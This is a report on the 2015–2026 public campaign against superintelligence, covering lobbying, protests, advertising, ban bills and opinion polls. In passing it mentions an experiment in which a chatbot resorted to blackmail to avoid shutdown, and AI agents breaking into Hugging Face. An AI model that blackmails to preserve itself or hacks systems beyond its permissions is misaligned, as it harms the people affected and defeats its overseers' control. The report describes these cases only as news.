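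Over the past decade, donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants aimed at elite institutions, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money paid for training staff for laboratories, think tanks and government, but it did not produce a membership large enough for mass street protests.

By 2024 some insiders regretted this. Transformer cites a survey from about that time in which 17 prominent safety experts named the field's big mistakes, chiefly overly theoretical arguments and insularity. People from outside the field were also joining. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, and he now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to people without technical training.

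The commentator Anton Leicht still thinks a popular movement is a mistake. He argues that popular demands, such as a halt to building data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and he expects a movement that tries to please everyone to drop extinction from its list of concerns. He also fears that a clumsy campaign would lose the public's vague support for regulation and the credibility that the field's experts have. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them.

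### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a British non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, began with short campaigns on the government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI law and deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. It then adopted a simpler method, in which staff ask to meet a legislator, explain superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and make a specific request.

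Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, thinks persuasion is the easiest part because legislators already want to stay alive. In his experience, most have never heard of superintelligence, so the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them, and finding something a single backbencher can do. He also accuses other organisations of softening the warning for fear of looking extreme.

By February 2026 ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had backed its campaign by signing a short statement. The signatories noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction a global priority, and said superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but did not ask for a ban.

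A critic counted signatures from only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One of them, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on nearer problems, such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic also found a parliamentary motion against harmful chatbots, dated 3 February, with 33 signatures from MPs. Since that motion attracted almost as many MPs, the 35 signatures may show only that a fair number of MPs dislike AI.

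ControlAI's defenders replied that the critic was testing the wrong claim. They said policy experts had told the group that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, and that the 112 signatures proved those experts wrong. They also pointed to two House of Lords debates in January, one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic gave the debates little weight because the Lords debate between five and ten subjects every working day.

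If ControlAI reports the experts' advice fairly, the signatures do show that the advice was wrong. But the signatures are poor evidence that legislators will spend time on the subject or defy their party over it, and the critic was right to ask for such evidence. A search of five people's public remarks is also a weak test, because it would miss anything they did in private meetings with ministers.

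Better evidence came in the autumn. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The proposed ban went much further than the earlier statement's demands, and the Labour signatories' own government opposed it. Lake was due to open a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). The critic had doubted whether any MP counted the danger of an AI takeover among their five main issues, but Lake had become a plausible example.

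By September, though, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning, so MPs might have signed without ever meeting anyone from ControlAI. Researchers could compare how often MPs briefed by ControlAI signed with how often unbriefed MPs from the same party did. This would still overstate the briefings' effect somewhat, because MPs who accept a meeting about extinction are probably already more interested in the issue.

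### Marches and blockades

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries. It asks governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems and holds lawful protests. Stop AI, a smaller American group, was willing to break the law nonviolently. In October 2024 it announced that members would sit in front of the gate at OpenAI's San Francisco office, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried the same plea with mixed results.

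In a press release, Stop AI put the probability that general-purpose AI would cause extinction above 99 per cent, on the grounds that nobody can prove such a system will stay safe. The conclusion doesn't follow, since nobody can prove that a new bridge will stand for ever either, yet most bridges don't collapse. One of the group's organisers admitted that the release had skipped steps, but defended the figure with a longer argument. A reader warned him that people would discover that hardly any experts shared this figure and dismiss the group as cranks.

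In March 2026 a new movement, Stop the AI Race, rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had trained to make videos about AI risk. The speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other developer did too. That condition would address the companies' objection that none of them can stop alone. A writer for Transformer thought such hedged demands would attract a limited number of people, and described the crowd as mostly white men with signs that only insiders would understand.

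The slogans became simpler during the year. By November the movement wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an agency report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Some signs still used jargon, such as those outside Anthropic later that month that read "Ban RSI", as Africanews' *US* (2026) reported. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

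People march for different reasons. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three people at a PauseAI march in London in November, all of whom mentioned extinction. One of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, said his fear sounded "very crazy and very science fiction" but that many experts shared it. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered a rally in San Francisco the month before, where signs included "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The rally was part of the national walkout organised by Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions had founded in August. Lovely sits on the group's board.

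The table gives reporters' or organisers' estimates of attendance at protests in 2026. Its sources include *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (Anews, 2026) and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), which describes a protest at a technology conference.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London, offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Over 300 | Anews |
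| A Saturday in March | San Francisco, Anthropic | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | About 24 | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 24 | KQED |
| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 150 | La Nación |
| Saturday 14 November | Paris | About 100 (organisers' figure) | La Nación |
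| Saturday 21 November | London, Downing Street | Hundreds | Anews |

These are small crowds for cities of this size. The two smallest gathered on working days, so the table doesn't show that support fell in the autumn. It does suggest that the summer's hacking incidents did more to frighten legislators than to bring San Francisco residents to a protest on a Thursday morning. Total turnout was higher than any single row shows, because the October walkout covered 50 cities and campuses and the 14 November protest covered about 20 cities.

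A small protest can reach many people through the press because it gives reporters an event, a photograph and somebody to quote. For example, a newspaper in Buenos Aires covered the 150-person protest in San Francisco.

### Advertisements about children and work

Advertising reaches people who don't go to protests. In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million American campaign. That is nearly as much as Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2017.

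Combs's *'Protect what's human'* describes two of the 60-second films. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise children. In the other, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that those hands must build what comes next. The closing text is an appeal to viewers to regulate AI. Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. She had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot. The parties settled out of court.

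The wording that Combs quotes doesn't refer to extinction or superintelligence, although FLI had published its call for a prohibition only months before. The choice makes sense if the aim is to win support for regulation quickly. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. A mother who has seen her son talk to a chatbot until midnight can want some rules without having a theory of machine goals. Sherman defends this approach in general. His main worry is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to approach it indirectly, through other issues.

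The risk is that supporters leave once their own concern is addressed. Someone who joins because they worry about children using chatbots may be content with a law on that alone, which a company could obey while building a superintelligence. The $8 million shows how seriously FLI took the public, but it isn't evidence that any viewer changed their mind.

### Paying for video

ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026 when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it. A video the group paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme fronted by Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

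One reason for the gap is that a sponsor buys access to an audience that somebody else spent years building, while a campaign group's own channel starts with almost no viewers. These sponsored videos were also individual successes, and others may have done much worse. Still, the figures suggest that a campaign group does better to pay for a place on someone else's channel than to make another film for its own.

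Other groups train creators rather than hire them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took about a dozen people with existing audiences, including one who had made videos about romance novels, and required them to devote 60 per cent of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the programme, wanted to reach people who would never see the field's long blog posts. One fellow, Janet Oganah, discusses AI mainly in terms of jobs, and about 70 per cent of her audience are women. FLI has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme, which plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

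At the fellowship's closing event, Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, advised the fellows to stop using technical vocabulary. He practised by telling strangers in bars and airports that everyone might die, and found they were happy to talk about it.

Competition for attention can push video makers toward more alarming titles. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, but the video flopped. He then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views.

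View counts measure how often a video was played, but not whether viewers stayed until the message about AI, watched it twice, or believed any of it. Green took money from ControlAI and interviewed one of the writers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His viewers could also remain unconvinced.

Cost per minute of AI content watched would be a fairer measure than views. Suppose a group pays $50,000 for each of two videos, and both get a million views. One is about AI throughout, and people watch four minutes of it on average, so each minute costs 1.25 cents. The other is about volcanoes, with a one-minute message on AI that half the viewers skip, so each minute on AI costs ten cents, eight times as much. This measures only attention, so to find out whether a video changed beliefs, the group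 would have to survey people who had seen it and similar people who hadn't.

The largest creator campaign so far began on 3 October 2026. Team Human, with support from the Center for AI Safety, recruited creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, including Species. The creators asked their followers to sign a statement saying that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The center promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. The subscriber total overstates the audience because it counts a person who follows six of the channels six times, and that person may not watch any of the videos. The number of signatures will be a better guide because signing takes some effort.

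It also ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and helped host a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives. The winning song was about what people lose when machines make art, and the third-place song was about building something nobody can control.

### Money and the word "doomer"

The groups soon faced opponents with more money. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including to help defeat particular legislators, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed a total of $140 million. Both figures are far larger than FLI's advertising budget.

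Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump call the safety groups "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and seeking rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI before he launched his own super PAC.

The charge about Anthropic has some merit. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have paid for much of the work on AI safety, were also early investors in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories. But he sees a risk that many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. The charge is most plausible when advocates propose mild rules, which a large and careful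 company could afford to follow more easily than its competitors. It makes little sense when they propose a halt to the training of advanced systems, because that would stop Anthropic's main business as well as its competitors'.

The word "doomer" also lumps together people who want different things, from better testing to a worldwide ban, and makes them all sound like members of a sect. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks the large sums of money on both sides have also done damage. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist.

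### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. An online newsletter in his name had discussed existential risk and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years.

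PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in the AI safety field also quickly condemned the attack. Many of those who celebrated it online seem to have had no connection with the field and were apparently angry with rich executives in general. Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no link to the first suspect.

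OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among the industry figures who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". If the reports about the suspect are accurate, his reasoning drew at least partly on the warning, and campaigners can't dismiss that. A person who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. But speakers can't be blamed just for holding the belief, because Altman himself had signed the statement on extinction.

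The field has had one embarrassing case of a call for violence. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced from a podcast on which he had said that people ought to respond to the companies' race by going to their laboratories to "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that if the public understood the danger, it would reasonably want the work shut down.

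A writer in Transformer argued that organised politics makes such attacks less likely because it gives frightened people something useful to do. The writer noted that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is encouraging but rough, since few climate campaigners say that a handful of named companies could end human life within ten years.

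### Bills to ban superintelligence

Bills reflecting the groups' demands reached two legislatures in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems would escape human control. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Coxon's warning came at almost the same time, too late to have inspired the bill.

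A law banning superintelligence has to define it before it exists. Sobel's bill does so without comparing machines with human minds. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers an AI system able to do serious damage to Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This captures what people fear, but waiting for a system to meet the definition would be unsafe, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or systems that might contribute to a superintelligence. The reach of that power would depend heavily on how widely ministers interpret the term.

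The government said the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected this one to get little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a subject and put pressure on ministers.

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is much broader. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Casar in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out its terms. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Until the rules were written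 and the department was fully staffed, nobody could train or modify a system above 10²⁵ computing operations. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Leicht had feared that popular politics would push extinction out of the legislation, but this bill includes it in the definition of superintelligence.

The right-wing site RedState attacked the Sanders bill as "AI Doomerism". Its article *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quoted a claim that the bill "was drafted in London" by ControlAI with Tallinn's money. Tallinn does support ControlAI, but the claim exaggerates the group's role. ControlAI wrote the British bill and only advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. RedState's own article includes a quotation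 to the same effect.

Sanders and Casar's proposal also differs from what ControlAI wants. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes draft legislation that his staff had shown to congressional offices of both parties. It would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced development for a time. Miotti also rejects the companies' talk of "pacing", arguing that a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same outcome. Supporters of pacing could reply that a delay gives researchers time to learn how to control such a system, which is worth little only if one expects them to fail.

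Neither the White House nor the Republican majority in Congress was likely to accept the bill. Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wanted a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. The bills were still in committee, and unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto whatever passed. Communities approved about 33 local measures to restrict data centres that month, but Landes warns against reading these votes as support for a ban, because they were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

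Burnham moved some way towards the campaigners but did not accept their main demand. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year at the head of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he hoped to have an agreement signed in Manchester in November 2027. In September, the 70 lawmakers had asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. His four proposed guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, instead cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence that AI does good. Downing Street attributed his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute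 and the heads of AI laboratories.

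## How public awareness changed between 2015 and 2026

Pollsters asked Americans whether AI might end the human race years before anyone bought advertisements about the risk. The worry was already common in 2015, even among people who had heard nothing about recent progress in AI, so books and open letters were probably not its main source.

### Early polls and newspaper counts

In spring 2015, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, a total of 44 per cent. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question in late January 2023 and found 55 per cent worried. The margin of error was about 3 points for the first poll, before adjusting for weighting, and 5.7 for the second, so the 11-point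 rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The dates make it hard to credit any particular book or group. Monmouth first asked the question roughly nine months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and three months after the Puerto Rico letter, so it had no figure from before either one. The second poll came eight years and several books later, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction came too late to affect it.

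In 2015, how much people had heard about AI made little difference to whether they were worried. Of those who had heard a lot about recent developments, 44 per cent were worried, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. Graduates, the most likely readers of a book like Bostrom's, were the least worried at 28 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school.

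The changes by age also fit poorly with the idea that news about AI caused the worry. Between the two polls, the share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot rose from 12 to 45 per cent, the biggest increase of any age group. The share of them who were worried rose only from 44 to 46 per cent, while among people aged 55 and over it rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Each age group contained only a few hundred people, so any of these figures could be wrong by ten points.

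General pessimism about AI predates 2015. In 1987, the polling company Cambridge Reports found that 39 per cent of Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good. Monmouth University polls found 42 per cent in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023. Between 1987 and 2023, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 20 to 9 per cent, mostly because more people came to expect equal amounts of both.

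Because there were so few old polls, Fast and Horvitz used newspaper articles instead in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). (Horvitz had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.) They collected more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from three decades of The New York Times, and paid three people to read each one and mark the hopes and fears in it. Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the machines had more than tripled since the 1980s, though optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

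Fast and Horvitz said the cause of the rise in coverage was unclear. The rise began about four years before Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, so the popular books of 2013 and 2014 cannot have started it. It followed progress with neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Horvitz's panel. One paragraph that Fast and Horvitz quote as an example of the fear of losing control comes from an article about that panel, although the panel had wanted to reassure people.

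The tripling also comes from few articles. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. They counted a mention if one of the three readers had marked it, and when they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong. They found a similar trend in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. This suggests that the interest wasn't limited to the newspaper, but Reddit's users don't represent the public either.

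In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 22 per cent expected such machines to be bad for humanity on balance, and another 12 per cent expected them to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction. The center was then part of FHI, which wanted people to take the danger seriously, but the center had publicly registered its analysis in advance, which left less room to pick out convenient results.

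The typical respondent in 2018 also saw a 54 per cent chance that machines able to outperform a typical worker would exist by 2028, far sooner than most experts expected. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributed calm about AI to disbelief that anyone can build it, but the 2018 result means that some of the calm needs another explanation. However, the reviewer was writing about superintelligence, which would be considerably more capable than a machine that outperforms a typical worker.

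In April 2019, the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57 per cent of voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. He had questioned 1,004 registered voters, according to the television station KREM. The headline of Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) announced that a majority "now" recognised the threat, as if fewer had done so before. But Monmouth had asked whether people were worried, and someone can consider AI a threat without worrying about it. In date order, the figures of 44, 57 and 55 per cent seem to show a rise that stopped before ChatGPT existed, but they may only reflect the different questions the two pollsters asked.

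### People who name AI themselves

The questions in all of these polls introduced the idea that AI might be dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risks by informing the public, has measured unprompted awareness since December 2022. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Respondents count as aware if they list AI, robots or computers, but "technology" is too vague to count. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys, the last from August 2026.

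| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 |

The intervals account for random variation in who was surveyed. They assume that every survey had 300 respondents, the single figure the Observatory gives for the whole series. The standard error of the last change is then √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 3.7 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives roughly 7 points either way.

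The rise from 12 to 15 per cent could easily be chance, and the rise from 7 to 12 per cent only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The last two rises are much harder to attribute to chance. The increase over the whole period is 27 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 21 to 33, so sampling error can't account for it.

The Observatory also claims that awareness is rising faster over time, but the evidence for this is thin. A steady rise from 15 per cent in April 2024 to 34 per cent in August 2026 would have put awareness at about 29 per cent in December 2025. The survey that month found 24 per cent. With samples of 300, a 5-point gap could be due to chance, so the rise may have sped up in 2026 or may have been steady for two years. The Observatory itself calls its claim of faster growth speculative and says it has too few surveys to be sure.

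The way respondents were recruited adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they probably spend more time online than most Americans. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults online about AI risk and adjusted their answers to match the US population. The Observatory doesn't mention doing this. If the panel had always leaned towards people interested in technology, every figure would be too high, but this wouldn't create a rise. However, the panel's members may have changed since 2022, or may have taken part in more and more studies about AI, and either change could create an apparent rise.

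The question counts some people as aware who are not worried about AI, and misses some who know about the risk but dismiss it. Ruth, the hypothetical bus driver who thought of nuclear war and a new disease, might fill the third line with "robots" because she had seen a film. A computer scientist who has read Bostrom's book and thinks it nonsense would leave AI out and count as unaware. The Observatory admits that the method is rough, that some people do not answer seriously, and that the 34 per cent means little by itself.

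The Observatory has an interest in finding that awareness has risen, because it believes awareness makes regulation more likely and it wants its own work to have succeeded. However, it has kept the same question and the same rule for counting answers, and has offered its data to anyone who asks. Otto, who announced the December 2025 result on the Effective Altruism Forum, also said something unwelcome to campaigners, that he thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

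### Agreement and importance in 2026

By 2026 pollsters were asking about AI so often that their results seemed to contradict one another. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discussed a poll for the magazine The Argument, completed before the summer's hacking incidents. *The AI Safety Majority* came from the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the bill from Sanders and Casar. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) described a poll by the firm Public First for Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

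| Date in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% yes | Jain |
| June | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban | AI Policy Institute |
| Published 9 September | Over 1,300 likely voters | For or against the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% for, 25% against | Common Dreams |
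| 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Blaze |
| 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate | The Blaze |
| Published 30 September | Americans | Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Support for stopping AI development apparently varied with the alternatives people were offered. It was 68 per cent when Data for Progress asked voters whether they supported or opposed a bill to do so, and 48 per cent when Public First offered continued development as the alternative, with 22 per cent saying they didn't know. It was 21 per cent when the AI Policy Institute also offered required safety standards, which most people preferred to a ban. When the institute made people choose between a temporary ban and no regulation,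 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly describes a public that wants to slow AI down without stopping it.

The 68 per cent also does not mean that support for a ban had grown. An earlier YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, found that nearly as many people already wanted regulation to keep superintelligence from ever existing.

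The 63 per cent in the Politico poll combines the 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described all three groups as afraid. Calling a risk moderate doesn't necessarily mean fearing it, since many people would say the same of a serious car accident and still drive to work.

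Republicans and Democrats are close together in some of these polls and far apart in others. Data for Progress found that 63 per cent of Republican voters and 72 per cent of Democrats favoured the bill. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

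Warnings about AI risk have been least successful at making the issue a priority for the public. Before any of these polls, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, had reported that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank AI low among public issues. In the poll for The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

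In the same poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about one in fourteen of them, or 2 per cent of all voters, put AI among their top two issues. Among voters as a whole the proportion was about one in seventeen, so those who expected extinction were barely more likely to treat AI as a priority. Some respondents may have agreed with the statement without really believing it, and others may have believed it but seen nothing that a politician could do.

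In September the Democratic pollster David Shor published newer figures, which thezvi reproduced. Sixty-four per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, an issue on which politicians often campaign. Shor's firm had already found AI rising in importance in the spring, when it mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But the ranking covers everything people associate with AI, and more voters in the September poll expected widespread job losses (80 per cent) than thought AI might threaten humanity's survival.

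### ChatGPT, the hacks and Coxon's resignation

The Observatory ran its first survey in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it has no figure from before the launch. The 5-point rise over the next four months fits the idea that using a capable chatbot made people think of AI as a possible danger. So does the finding in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), from a repeated, nationally representative survey, that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. But the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME appeared in March 2023, shortly before the Observatory's second survey, and either could have caused some of the rise.

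The next twelve months were a better test of the effect of expert warnings, because Hinton left Google, the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction, and the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. Unprompted awareness rose by only 3 points. The interval includes increases of up to 8 points, so the warnings may have had a moderate effect that a survey of 300 people could not detect. A very large effect is unlikely, unless it faded before April 2024.

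Awareness then rose by 9 points in the twenty months to December 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence both came out near the end of that period. Many better AI products also came out then, and far more people were using them. Because awareness was surveyed only at the start and end of the period, the results cannot show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

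The August 2026 survey followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the Observatory guesses that faster progress and the "rogue AI summer" caused the latest rise. This is a reasonable guess. When Jain and his colleagues discussed their pre-incident poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI, and a small one occurred within weeks. But the eight months between the Observatory's surveys also included FLI's advertisements, ControlAI's sponsored videos, the attack on Altman's house and the letter from employees of AI companies. The Observatory did no survey in June, so nobody can say how much of the 10-point rise came before the break-in.

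Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people in the industry privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Others then supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right and that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

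Someone who resigns gives up a job, so a resignation is harder to dismiss as publicity for the company than a signature from its chief executive. thezvi called Coxon's departure the tipping point after the Hugging Face incident. Shor's figures give this some support. He reported that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year. But other news that September may have contributed to the rise. Within days of the resignation, the head of Anthropic had published an essay in favour of slowing down, and the bill from Sanders and Casar was in the news. A rise measured over one week may also shrink once the headlines change.

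Coxon's warning cannot explain two of the figures quoted most often that autumn. The Observatory had already recorded its 34 per cent in August, and Data for Progress published its 68 per cent one day after he resigned, too soon for the warning to have influenced many answers.

Judging by the dates, products and events seem to have raised public awareness more than books and campaigns did. Awareness hardly changed in the year when experts issued their most famous warnings, while salience jumped after a hack and a resignation. By then, I. J. Good's argument had been in print for more than sixty years, and no argument about machine goals had changed in July. This judgement is tentative because it rests on five small surveys and a handful of polls. It also leaves out a possible slower effect of books, which may prepare people, including reporters, to see a hack by AI agents as a loss of control.

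### How a test could separate the causes

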